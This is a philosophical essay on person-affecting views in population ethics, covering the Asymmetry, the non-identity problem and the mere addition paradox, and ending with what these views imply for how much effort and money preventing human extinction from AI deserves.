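# Person-affecting population ethics and the priority of preventing human extinction from AI

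## What person-affecting views say and the problems they must solve

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, ever live. Person-affecting views are a family of views in this field on which, other things equal, we may create people with good lives but need not. Jan Narveson summed up the idea in 1973 when he wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) takes this neutrality to be our most common intuition about population and finds it in ordinary policy. Economists who put a value on safer roads count the lives saved but leave out the children and grandchildren the survivors will go on to have, though these people will far outnumber the survivors.

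Philosophers in this field describe an outcome by listing who exists in it and each person's welfare level, a number for how well that person's whole life goes. The number is positive if the life is good for the person and negative if it is bad. The main rival to person-affecting views is the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare. On this view, adding a person at level 10 without affecting anyone else is as good as raising an existing person from 40 to 50, because each change adds 10 to the sum. The total view notoriously implies what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population whose members' lives are barely worth living would be better. But Greaves reports in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, that every known alternative also has serious drawbacks.

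The dispute matters for human extinction because the total view counts all the good lives that extinction would prevent, and a person-affecting view does not. Greaves (2016), in *Extinction risk and population ethics*, a lecture that lists artificial intelligence among the possible causes, calls the two resulting attitudes "serious" and "dismissive". On the serious view, the lost lives might be worth 100,000 times as much as improving every life by 10% for a century, so even a tiny cut in extinction risk is very valuable. On the dismissive view, extinction is bad because of what happens to the people alive at the time. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, isolates the disagreement by imagining that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years, even though this means having no children. Nobody's life is cut short, but human history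 ends. Parfit thought this would probably be very much worse than our having successors, but someone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody has no grounds to agree.

### Two premises and their consequences

Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT (2024), in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, begins with the argument that such views have to resist. Happiness, friendship and knowledge are good; creating happy people brings more of them into the world; and the more good things, the better. The classic way to resist it rests on two premises:

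1. One outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone.
2. Existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing.

Both claims are hard to deny. If an outcome is better for nobody, it is puzzling how it could be better at all. And if existing were better for someone than not existing, then not existing would be worse for that person, even though there would be nobody for it to be worse for.

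Suppose that we create a happy person and affect nobody else. Our act is not better for the new person, by the second premise, or for anyone else. It therefore does not make the outcome better, by the first premise, and the argument from good things fails. The person-affecting theorist wants this conclusion, but the same reasoning implies that creating a miserable person is not bad, since existing is no worse for her than never existing and nobody else is affected. It also implies that creating barely happy people is no worse than creating different, very happy people instead. The very happy people never exist and so lose nothing, and the barely happy people lose nothing either.

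Few people accept the second of these results. Most people drawn to Narveson's slogan want the Asymmetry, the pair of claims that we ought not to create bad lives and are not required to create good ones. Pummer observes in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that many find both claims plausible. Person-affecting thinking appears to explain them. If we create a miserable child, that child exists and suffers from our decision, whereas declining to create a happy child looks like what *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* calls "a victimless crime".

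But the premises as they stand do not imply the Asymmetry. The obvious repair is to weaken the second premise so that existing can be worse for a person than not existing, but never better. Parfit argued that this change could not be justified. Suppose that Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. If Sam's life would be bad for him, even though he would not have existed to benefit from avoiding it, then it is bad because of what it contains, not by comparison with never existing. A happy life must then be good for the person who lives it in the same way. Parfit called these existential harms and benefits.

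A different defence appeals to complaints rather than benefits. It holds that no act is wrong unless it wrongs someone, and that people who never exist cannot be wronged. Parfit granted that this has force, but replied that people we do create may have reason to be grateful, and that doing good matters as well as avoiding complaints. This seems right, but it shows at most that we have some reason to create happy people, and the Asymmetry denies only that we are required to.

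### The non-identity problem

The remaining consequence, about creating barely happy people in place of very happy ones, has proved the hardest to accept. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, pointed out that if your parents had conceived a month earlier or later, a different egg and sperm would have met and you would never have existed. He then imagined a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start that has bad effects throughout his life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start.

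Suppose a woman had a baby when she could have waited and given a later child a better life. Her decision was not worse for the child she had, though it is natural to say it was, because his life is worth living and his only alternative was never to exist. Nor was it worse for the later child, who does not exist. Most people still think she should have waited. The non-identity problem is that a choice can seem wrong even though the people it leaves badly off would otherwise never have existed.

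The problem grows with the size of the decision. In Parfit's case *Depletion*, a community uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. The policy also changes who marries whom and when they conceive, so after a century or two, everyone alive is someone who would not have existed under conservation. Millions of people have far poorer lives than others would have had under conservation, yet the policy was worse for none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* notes that the same reasoning would excuse almost any neglect of the climate.

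Some philosophers accept the result. David Boonin grants that such choices make things go much worse and denies that they are wrong. Someone who wishes to say that they do not even make things worse has an additional argument to meet, which EJT credits to Tomi Francis. Adam already exists, and we are to choose among three outcomes:

| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Steve |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 99 | 100 | – |
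| E | 100 | 99 | – |
| F | 99 | – | 1 |

D and E are equally good, since the only difference is that two people's levels are swapped. E is better than F, since Adam gains and a much happier person exists in place of Steve. So D is better than F, even though Adam is at 99 in both and they differ only in that D has Eve at 100 where F has Steve at 1. One could object to the first step by giving Adam's welfare extra weight because he already exists. That does not help much, because the argument still works if Eve's level in D is raised enough to offset the extra weight.

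### Better outcomes and permissible acts

Another way out is to ask what we may do instead of which outcomes are better. Most people think that we may decline to risk our lives for a stranger, even when taking the risk would have the better result. Parfit thought that we could even have a duty to bring about the worse outcome. In one case, Jack is seventy and about to die. We can either give him one more year or make the next person to exist Jane, who would live to eighty, instead of Sally, who would live to sixty. Parfit held that the outcome with Jane is better, but that it is fairly plausible that we ought to give Jack the extra year.

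Given this gap, a person-affecting theorist can concede that an extra happy person makes the world better but deny that we must create one. EJT uses a simple choice to show how person-affecting views in this sense differ. We can create Amy at welfare level 1 or Bobby at level 100, and nobody else is affected. On a narrow view, we may do either. On a wide view, we must create Bobby if we are going to create one of them, though we could create nobody if the choice were between Bobby and nobody. The 14-year-old girl's decision is therefore wrong on the wide view, other things equal, but not on the narrow view.

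Parfit's 2017 proposal, the Wide Principle, is easy to confuse with a wide view. On this principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have, whether or not they are the same people. Clare's child who lives to forty gets a smaller existential benefit than the child who would have lived to eighty if she had waited two months to conceive, and that is what is wrong with conceiving now. The rival narrow principle counts only what is worse for particular people, and it goes badly wrong in cases like the following. In the first outcome, Tom has fifty years of pain and Harry has one day. In the second, Tom never exists, Dick has one day of pain and Harry has two. Only Harry exists in both outcomes, and he does worse in the second, so the narrow principle ranks the second as worse, which Parfit called absurd.

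Parfit had rejected the Wide Principle in 1984 because it seemed to lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2017 he divided it into two parts. Under the resulting Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. Compare a million people at level 1,000 with a hundred billion people at level 1. The second group has a hundred times the total benefit, but each member has a thousandth as much. Parfit judged that the loss to each person matters more, which the principle allows but doesn't establish, because it has no rule for weighing the two. In the unfinished draft, which he submitted the day before he died, he allowed that other arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion might survive. Although the principle is worded in person-affecting terms, it gives up Narveson's neutrality because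 it counts existential benefits, so additional happy lives make an outcome better in one way. Parfit concluded that it would be wrong to ignore risks to humanity's future.

### Broome's argument against neutrality

Broome argues that nobody can keep that neutrality as a claim about which outcomes are better. His argument compares three worlds. World A does not include a certain person, B is the same world with her added at wellbeing level 1, and C is the same world with her added at level 2. Everyone else fares equally well in all three.

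1. If adding her is neutral in the sense of leaving the world exactly as good, B is exactly as good as A.
2. For the same reason, C is exactly as good as A.
3. So B and C are exactly as good as each other.
4. But B and C contain the same people, and C is better for one of them and worse for none. So C is better than B.

The last two lines contradict each other, so at most one welfare level can be neutral in this sense. The intuition was that a whole range of levels is neutral.

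The standard reply is that "neither better nor worse" need not mean "equally good". Sartre described a student torn between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Neither option seems better, but they are not equal either, since slightly improving one would not make it better than the other. If B and C are each incomparable with A in this way, that does not determine how B and C compare, so C can be better than B without contradiction.

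Broome replies that this sort of neutrality can cancel out real harms. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, gives a compact version, a relative of Parfit's mere addition paradox:

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 4 | – |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Q only adds Cain to P, so Q is not worse than P. R is better than Q, because the same three people exist, Cain gains more than Eve loses, and welfare is more equal. So R is not worse than P. But R differs from P in only two ways: Eve loses a unit, which is bad, and Cain is added, which is supposedly neutral. Adding Cain has therefore offset Eve's loss, though one would expect a bad change and a neutral change to be bad together. Broome calls such neutrality "greedy". He applies the point to global warming, which will kill tens of millions of people and also change the size of every later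 generation. If changes in population are neutral and greedy, they will probably offset the deaths, and warming will not be bad at all. Broome finds this absurd and rejects the intuition that adding people is neutral.

Rabinowicz disagrees, because he distinguishes a change that makes no difference to the value of the world from a change that makes the world neither better nor worse. If a change of the first kind is combined with a loss, the result should still be worse, but this need not hold for the second kind. Defenders of incomparability claim only that adding people is a change of the second kind. He adds that, on Broome's own theory, adding people can also keep a loss from making the world determinately worse, because the theory has a single neutral level whose location is vague. Suppose that Adam and Eve's welfare falls from 30 and 40 to 3 each while a hundred people come into existence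 at level 3. This change is an improvement if the neutral level is 1 and a disaster if it is 3. If the level is vague between 1 and 3, there is no fact of the matter about whether the change is better or worse.

Rabinowicz argues persuasively that neutrality is consistent, but the version he defends is of little use to someone who hoped to set future people aside. Subtracting people is as "greedy" as adding them, in that it can offset the badness of other changes. If the lives that extinction prevents fall within the neutral range, their absence could therefore offset the badness of everyone now alive dying, and extinction would be no worse than survival. People who dismiss future lives did not mean to go that far. This conclusion also conflicts with an intuition that Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, finds even among people attracted to neutrality, that human extinction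 would be very bad.

### Greaves and MacAskill

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill are the best-known defenders of longtermism, the view that our decisions should take account of even very distant consequences. Their argument depends on Broome's conclusion or something like it. *It's Good To Create Happy People* reports their estimate that each dollar spent on reducing existential risk adds ten billion people to the expected future population. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality and Longtermism*, describes the objection that if neutrality is right, the extra lives do not by themselves make the world better, and the calculation rests on a mistake.

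Greaves rejects the person-affecting options one by one. The view that adding a person leaves the world equally good fails for Broome's reason. The view that populations of different sizes are always incomparable, which Ralf Bader has developed, implies that a million blissful people are no better than a million and one wretched ones. A presentist view, which counts only the interests of people alive now, cannot rank a blissful future above a hellish one. She concludes that no person-affecting ranking of outcomes is coherent, that the total view is arguably the front-runner, and that reducing extinction risk is therefore extremely important. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill similarly argues that every defence of neutrality fails, and he inclines towards accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

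The elimination is incomplete. Greaves's survey describes another family of theories, from Melinda Roberts, Christopher Meacham, Larry Temkin and others, that rank outcomes by how far people fall short of the best they could have had. She objects to these theories, but not for contradicting themselves. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, accepts Broome's argument against unrestricted neutrality but keeps a restricted version, on which adding people is neutral only if no other outcome would have been better for those people. Greaves also eliminates only rankings of outcomes, not views about which acts are wrong. Broome concludes by allowing that a couple who could make the world better by having a child may do nothing wrong in having none, and that we might have no responsibility for the size of the population at all.

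## Attempts to build a coherent person-affecting theory

Parfit's mere addition paradox shows how hard it is to keep all our ordinary judgments about adding people. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, states it with three outcomes:

| Outcome | First ten people | Second ten people |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 10 | – |
| W2 | 10 | 5 |
| W3 | 9 | 9 |

If we can choose only between W1 and W2, either seems permissible, since W2 just adds ten people with good lives. If we can choose only between W2 and W3, we should choose W3, which has the same number of people but an average welfare of 9 instead of 7.5. If we can choose only between W1 and W3, we should choose W1. With larger gaps in numbers and welfare, preferring W3 to W1 would mean accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

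Now suppose all three are available, and a third option never changes how the other two compare. W2 is wrong because of W3, and W3 is wrong because of W1. But W1 was permissible only if W2 was, so W1 is wrong too, and no option is permissible. Meacham proves that the contradiction remains if instead W2 is required in the first choice, or W3 is also permissible in the third. The inconsistency here is real, as it is in Broome's argument against neutrality, and every theory has to give something up to escape it. The total view gives up the preference for W1 over W3, because total welfare is 100 in W1, 150 in W2 and 180 in W3.

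### Roberts's variabilism

Under Melinda Roberts's theory, variabilism, a person suffers a loss whenever we could have given her more welfare than we did. The loss counts morally if and only if she exists in the outcome where she suffers it. A gain counts only if it prevents a loss that counts.

Suppose we could create a child at wellbeing level 5. If we don't, she loses 5, but the loss doesn't count because she doesn't exist in that outcome. If we do, she gains 5, but the gain doesn't count either, because it only prevents a loss that doesn't count. We may therefore create her or not. If she would instead be at −5, creating her imposes a loss of 5 on someone who exists, and this counts fully against creating her.

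Variabilism therefore contains both halves of the Asymmetry without contradiction, but it does little to explain them. Someone who doubts the Asymmetry will ask why a loss counts wherever the person who bears it exists, when a gain does not. Roberts answers that treating gains the same way would fail to capture the Asymmetry, but this is a good reason only for people who already accept it.

The theory is also narrow. If the 14-year-old girl has a child now, the happier child she could have had later never exists, so that child's loss does not count. Roberts accepts this result and sees no clear wrongdoing in having a happy child instead of a different, happier one, provided everyone else does as well as possible.

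Thornley points out in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that Roberts specifies which losses matter but not how they determine what we ought to do. If outcomes W2 and W3 contain the same twenty people, and W1 contains only the first ten, then the second ten each lose 4 units of welfare in W2 and the first ten each lose 1 in W3. We need a further rule to turn these losses into a verdict.

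### Meacham's harm minimization

Meacham holds that we must do the least harm. A person's harm in an outcome is the gap between her welfare there and her highest welfare in any available outcome, where an outcome in which she doesn't exist counts as 0. An outcome's total harm is the sum of these gaps for the people who exist in it. If a child would otherwise not exist, she therefore suffers no harm with a welfare of 5, and a harm of 5 with a welfare of −5.

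| Available outcomes | Harm in W1 | Harm in W2 | Harm in W3 | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1, W2 | 0 | 0 | – | W1 or W2 |
| W2, W3 | – | 40 | 10 | W3 |
| W1, W3 | 0 | – | 10 | W1 |
| W1, W2, W3 | 0 | 40 | 10 | W1 |

In the three-way choice, the first ten people's best level is 10 and the second ten's is 9. W2 does 40 units of harm because ten people are 4 below their best, and W3 does 10 because ten people are 1 below theirs. The theory gives all three pairwise judgments we wanted. It avoids the contradiction through option-set dependence, so we may choose W2 if the only alternative is W1, but not if W3 is also available.

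These sums require us to know who in one outcome corresponds to whom in another. Here Meacham borrows an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, for whom "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if some sufficiently similar person in another possible world, a counterpart of Bob, is a plumber. For moral purposes, Meacham proposes that we use a pairing of counterparts that meets four conditions:

1. Nobody has two counterparts in the same outcome, and no two people share one.
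2. Anyone who exists before the choice has a counterpart with exactly the same history up to that time.
3. The pairing gives as many people as possible a counterpart.
4. No other pairing that meets the first three conditions gives the outcome we are assessing a lower harm.

He calls these counterpart relations "saturating", after the third condition, which also makes his view wide. Suppose that the 14-year-old girl will have a wellbeing of 10 whatever she does, and that her child will have a wellbeing of 5 if she has one now and 10 if she waits. The third condition makes the two possible children counterparts, so having a child now does 5 units of harm and is wrong. But on the ordinary understanding of identity, nobody suffers this harm. Meacham allows that someone could call the resulting view merely "person-affecting-ish", and the complaint seems fair, though it is not a charge of inconsistency.

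### The price of option-set dependence

Option-set dependence is sometimes what we would expect. If our only options are to create a child with welfare level 5 or to create nobody, we may do either. If we could also create the same child with welfare level 10, creating her at level 5 looks wrong, though creating nobody still seems permissible.

A second argument from Tomi Francis, relayed by EJT, makes the dependence harder to accept. In outcome A, a hundred existing people have a welfare level of 40. In B, they and ten billion new people are all at 41. In C, the hundred are at 40 and the ten billion are at 100. B seems better than A, and C better than B, so C should be better than A, though it differs from A only in having additional happy people. On Meacham's theory, we must choose B if A is the only alternative. If C is also available, B involves 590 billion units of harm, 59 for each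 new person, while A and C each involve 100 in total. We may then choose A or C but not B.

EJT objects that this is harm only in a technical sense. If we can give a stranger £0, £10 or £11 and we give £10, we leave the stranger worse off than we could have, but we haven't harmed them in the ordinary sense. Everyone in B has an equally good life, so it is strange that the harm to the new people should allow us to choose A, where they don't exist and the original hundred are worse off. We therefore can't defend harm minimization by appealing to the ordinary wrongness of hurting people. It needs the more debatable claim that leaving someone worse off than they could have been matters in itself.

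Meacham also uses option-set dependence to answer the impossibility theorems of Gustaf Arrhenius and others, which show that no theory can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions. He replies that the theorems assume a ranking of outcomes that doesn't change with the available options, and that they matter only if this ranking bears on what we ought to do. He denies that any ranking has both features. The reply works if we accept option-set dependence, but the main argument for accepting it is that we cannot otherwise keep the three judgments about mere addition.

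In an objection that Meacham calls Asymmetric Creation, we can create nobody, two people at welfare levels 5 and 10, or two people at levels 6 and 9. The theory matches the worse-off person in one pair with the worse-off person in the other, and does the same for the better-off people. Whichever pair we create, one person is then 1 below his or her best level, so the theory requires us to create nobody. Yet creating either pair would have been permissible if the other had not been available.

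Meacham thinks this seems odd only because we slip back into assuming that a third option cannot matter. He compares a choice between creating nobody, a pair at 5 and 10, and a pair at 10 and 20, where we readily agree that being able to create the better pair makes it wrong to create the worse one. But we may still create the better pair in that case. In Asymmetric Creation, there are two almost equally good ways of creating happy people, and the availability of each makes the other wrong. It is hard to believe that having both available obliges us to create nobody.

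Sequences of choices cause further trouble. In a case from *The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2025), Wilma will have a welfare level of 10 if she remains childless. If she has a child, Pebbles, Wilma will be at 12 and Pebbles at −1. If she first takes a burdensome cure for her genetic disease, Wilma will be at 2 and Pebbles at 10. The harms in these three options are 2, 11 and 10 respectively, so harm minimization implies that Wilma should remain childless. Campbell and Kaczmarek count this in its favour, since several rival theories require her to take the cure and have the child.

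But suppose Wilma can remain childless only by first destroying the cure. Once she has, childlessness does 2 units of harm and having a miserable child does 1, so she must have the miserable child. She cannot permissibly carry out the plan that was permissible at the start. Campbell and Kaczmarek suggest that defenders of the Asymmetry should either deny that this is incoherent or reject one of the verdicts that lead to it.

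### Temkin's intransitivity

Larry Temkin answered the mere addition paradox differently, arguing in a 1987 article that the factors that matter can differ from one comparison to the next. When we compare W1 with W2, the inequality in W2 does not count against W2, because it comes only from adding people with good lives. When we compare W2 with W3, the inequality does count, and so does the gain to the people at 5. On this essentially comparative view, how good an outcome is depends on what it is compared with. "Better than" therefore need not be transitive: W3 can be better than W2, and W2 at least as good as W1, even though W3 is worse than W1.

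Not all of Temkin's factors are person-affecting. Commenting on EJT's essay, Matthew Rendall recalls Temkin's example of a choice between creating three people with welfare levels of 50 each and three different people with levels of 40, 50 and 60. Many would prefer the equal outcome, although it is better for nobody in particular.

The standard objection is that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. "Better" is the comparative of "good", as "taller" is of "tall", and nobody would accept a circle of people each taller than the next. Meacham suggests that if the meaning of "better, all things considered" guarantees that the relation is transitive, independent of the available options and tied to what we ought to do, then Temkin can reply that no such relation exists. Even if the objection is right about how to use the word, it doesn't show that the considerations that should guide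 us form a consistent ranking.

A more practical difficulty arises if the first ten people in W2 are at 11 instead of 10. Then W2 is better than W1, W3 is better than W2, and W1 is better than W3, so whichever we choose, another outcome was better. Temkin needs a further principle to determine what we should do. Meacham does not. If the first ten people already exist, the harms in W1, W2 and W3 are 10, 40 and 20, so on his view we should choose W1. His ranking is transitive within each set of options, but how he ranks two outcomes can change when the options change. Temkin can keep his ranking of each pair fixed if he accepts that the rankings form a cycle.

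### Frick and Bader

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, tries to explain the Asymmetry by rejecting the idea that well-being is something to promote. He argues that our reasons to give a person well-being are conditional on her existence. He compares this to promising, where we have reason not to make a promise we can't keep, but no reason to make one just because we could keep it. Similarly, we have reason to ensure that anyone we create has a life worth living. If a person's life would be miserable, we can comply only by not creating her; if it would be happy, we comply whether we create her or not. Frick adds that, if we are going to create someone, we have reason to choose the person whose life would go best, so his view is wide. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, object that his explanation relies on a further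 asymmetry which he leaves unexplained. Aaron (2022) rejects both the analogies and the argument that reasons to act for people's sake cannot be reasons to create them. Frick defends the disputed step by arguing that a person who never exists has no moral status to make her missing happiness matter. This will persuade only those who think that happiness matters solely because of the people who have it.

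Bader's *Person-affecting utilitarianism* begins with Jonathan Bennett's complaint about philosophers who deplore a situation where "some happiness lacks a person". Bader accepts that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, since someone who never exists has no welfare level to compare, not even 0. He ranks populations of the same size by total welfare and treats populations of different sizes as incomparable. W3 is therefore better than W2, and W1 is incomparable with both, so he avoids the paradox by giving up the judgment that W1 is better than W3. His ranking doesn't depend on which options are available. But if we may choose any outcome unless a better one is available, what we may choose still depends on the options, since the availability of W3 makes it wrong to choose W2. Because he treats populations of different sizes as incomparable, he also can't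 say that adding a miserable person makes things worse. In *The asymmetry*, he therefore uses his person-affecting view to explain only one half of the Asymmetry and derives the other from a separate requirement of structural consistency.

### Thornley's dilemma

All these theories escape the contradiction in the mere addition paradox. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* sets out Elliott Thornley's argument that any such theory still has implausible implications. It adds a third option, creating both at 10, to the earlier choice between Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100. A defender of a narrow view must now accept at least one of three verdicts:

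- *We may still create only Amy.* But creating both would be better for Amy, would add another good life, and would be perfectly equal.
- *We may create both.* But this leaves Bobby at 10 when he could have been at 100, only to add a mediocre life for Amy.
- *We must create only Bobby.* But then the option of creating both makes it wrong to create only Amy, even though creating both is itself wrong.

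To show how odd the last of these is, EJT recalls a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry. When he was told there was also cherry, he said he would have blueberry instead.

Roberts's theory points to creating only Bobby. Amy loses 9 if we create her alone, Bobby loses 90 if we create both, and nobody suffers a loss that counts if we create Bobby alone. MichaelStJules, a commenter on EJT's essay, replies that the pie story is misleading because nothing explains why Morgenbesser changes his mind, whereas a narrow view explains why we should change ours. This is a good reply, because once Amy could have been at 10, she loses something by being left at 1. The original verdict, that we may create Amy instead of Bobby, remains hard to believe.

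Meacham and Frick avoid the problem because their views never permit creating Amy instead of Bobby. Temkin can also avoid it by appealing to considerations that are not person-affecting. Bader ranks Bobby alone above Amy alone, but his view cannot compare outcomes containing one person with outcomes containing two, so he seems committed to permitting us to create both at 10.

Thornley tests wide views with a different case. Pulling the left lever creates Amy with a welfare of 1. Bobby will exist with a welfare of 100 unless we pull the right lever. We must make a final decision about the left lever before we reach the right one. Each decision on its own is about whether to create one happy person, so it seems that we may pull the left lever and then the right, leaving only Amy. Now suppose the levers are tied together, so that we must pull both or neither. A wide view forbids pulling both,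 though the result for Amy and Bobby is the same as when we pull them one at a time.

We could instead forbid the combination however it comes about, but then what we may do depends on the distant past. Before telling a friend whether she may have a child, we would need to know about every earlier opportunity she had. If she had once declined to have a happier child, she would not be permitted to have this one, however wonderful its life would be. EJT shows that no compromise avoids both problems. Suppose that pulling the tied levers is wrong. If tying makes no difference, it is also wrong to pull the right lever after the left. If the past makes no difference either, it is wrong to pull the right lever at all, so we must create Bobby. This contradicts the person-affecting view, but the argument assumes that neither tying nor the past makes a difference, so a wide view that rejects one of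 these assumptions is consistent.

On Meacham's theory, it matters whether the levers are tied. Pulling the tied levers does 99 units of harm, but once Amy's existence is settled, declining to create Bobby does none. Frick seems committed to the same result, since his reason to prefer the happier person applies only when we are choosing between two people. MichaelStJules defends such verdicts. He says that before we touch either lever, a plan that produces only Amy is wrong, because we could still produce only Bobby. After we have created Amy, we can no longer produce only Bobby, so we may decline to create him. We should therefore commit ourselves in advance not to end up with Amy alone.

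EJT asks why we should make that commitment. It is not better for Amy, and if it is better for Bobby because he gets to exist, we seem to have reason to create him in any case. But on a wide view, we should already choose Bobby over Amy in a single choice, even though choosing Amy would be worse for nobody, and the same reason can support the commitment. The commitment does not help someone who creates Amy without foreseeing the second lever. That person may then decline to create Bobby, and so reach the outcome that would have been wrong in a single choice without acting wrongly at either step.

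## What person-affecting views imply about AI extinction risk

If advanced AI killed everyone, about 8 billion people would lose the rest of their lives. Every person-affecting view counts this loss, because these people already exist and nearly all of them would be better off living. Even a 1% risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who die from all causes in an ordinary year. So someone who gives no weight to future people still has a reason to prevent extinction. The strength of that reason depends on what prevention costs and whether there are reasons against it.

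### What existing lives are worth

When US agencies assess safety rules, they value a life at around $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to AI and gives no weight to future generations. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than annual US GDP per person. For comparison, the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

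How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can affect only half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that portion. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs.

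The zeros come from runs where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. Making spending five times less effective than in the baseline is enough to produce a zero. The assumed risk looks cautious, since Jones cites a 2024 survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones offers no data for the assumed effectiveness, so that figure is a guess.

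Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* using standard government cost-benefit analysis. They describe a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US up to $400 billion. They judge that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even valuing each life at $7 million and applying a steep 7% annual discount, they estimate the benefit at $646 billion, about 80% of which goes to Americans already alive.

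Most of this money would go to pandemic defences, and only up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance, so we can conclude little about AI from the total. But by the same arithmetic, the AI portion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points.

### Worth paying for or top priority

Passing a cost-benefit test is a low bar for someone deciding where a donation would do the most good. Suppose that $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. That saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. But if the same money does a tenth or a hundredth as much, the picture changes:

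| Cut in risk (percentage points) | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001 | 8,000 | $125,000 |

All three are bargains for a government that values a life at $10 million, but a donor has better alternatives. The charity evaluator GiveWell has typically estimated that its top charities save a life for several thousand dollars. At a round $5,000 per life, the $1 billion would have to cut the risk by 0.0025 percentage points to do as well. The required cut is perhaps 50% larger if we count years of life, because these charities mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

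Nobody can say with confidence which row of the table is right. On the total view this hardly matters, because so many future lives are at stake that reducing extinction risk would be cost-effective even if the last row were right. On a presentist view, the correct row determines whether reducing extinction risk is the best use of a donation or just one of many good ones.

The choice of view also affects what the money should buy. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges designed to help civilization recover after a catastrophe. These would do little for most people alive today, so a budget based only on the interests of present people would largely leave out refuges.

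### Whether future misery counts in favour of extinction

Theories built around the Asymmetry, such as Roberts's and Meacham's, also count the miserable lives that survival would bring. Richard Sikora and Nils Holtug concluded that anyone who accepts the Asymmetry must want humanity to die out, because some of our descendants will have bad lives if we carry on, and nobody would miss out in a way that counts if we all stopped having children.

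Extinction from AI seems easier to condemn than extinction through voluntary childlessness because it would kill people, but the harm of killing everyone now alive is limited, whereas the misery in a long future could keep growing. Suppose extinction would deprive each of 8 billion people of 40 units of welfare, or 320 billion in total. If humanity survives, there will be a trillion future people, 1% of them at a welfare level of −50. On Meacham's theory, those 10 billion people would suffer 500 billion units of harm. If these are the only two options, minimizing harm means choosing extinction, however happy the other 99% would be.

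Meacham has three replies. He thinks the example prompts irrelevant intuitions, for instance about a right to have children or the value of the species. He also denies that having a child generally leads to more harm than not having one, since either choice will change countless other lives. And he suggests that under uncertainty, we might measure harm by a person's expected welfare, so a child who will probably be happy has no complaint about being created.

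To remove distractions, Meacham imagines a deity choosing between two worlds full of thriving people. One world contains two additional people, one ecstatically happy and the other with a life barely not worth living. His theory implies that the deity should leave out the pair, and he no longer finds this counterintuitive. Many people will agree with him about the pair, but agreeing is much harder when leaving out the unhappy means ending humanity. His point about countless other lives doesn't help here either, because one couple's decision changes which people will exist later, while extinction means that no one will.

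The appeal to expected welfare is more promising, though it seems to miss the point if we know that somebody will be miserable and merely don't know who. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, offers principles that help to close this gap. He proposes that our obligations when choosing between two options stay the same if we do any of the following:

1. We change which states of the world a person's fortunes fall in, while keeping the probability of each pair of welfare levels the person could get from the two options.
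2. We swap people's fortunes within a state.
3. We multiply everyone by the same number.

Suppose a couple could have a child with a 99% chance of a happy life and a 1% chance of a miserable one. Now suppose a hundred children would be created instead, with a 99% chance that all are happy and a 1% chance that all are miserable. Finally, suppose each child's 1% chance of misery falls in a different state of the world, so that exactly one child is miserable whatever happens. By Thomas's principles, creating the hundred children in this last case is permissible if and only if having the single child is. Someone who thinks humanity must end because 1% of lives will be bad would therefore have to forbid couples from having a child with a 1% chance of a miserable life.

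Thomas uses Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it to explain how having the child could be permissible. The prospect of a good life doesn't require us to create anyone, but it can justify accepting some chance of a bad one. This keeps both halves of the Asymmetry while removing the pressure towards extinction.

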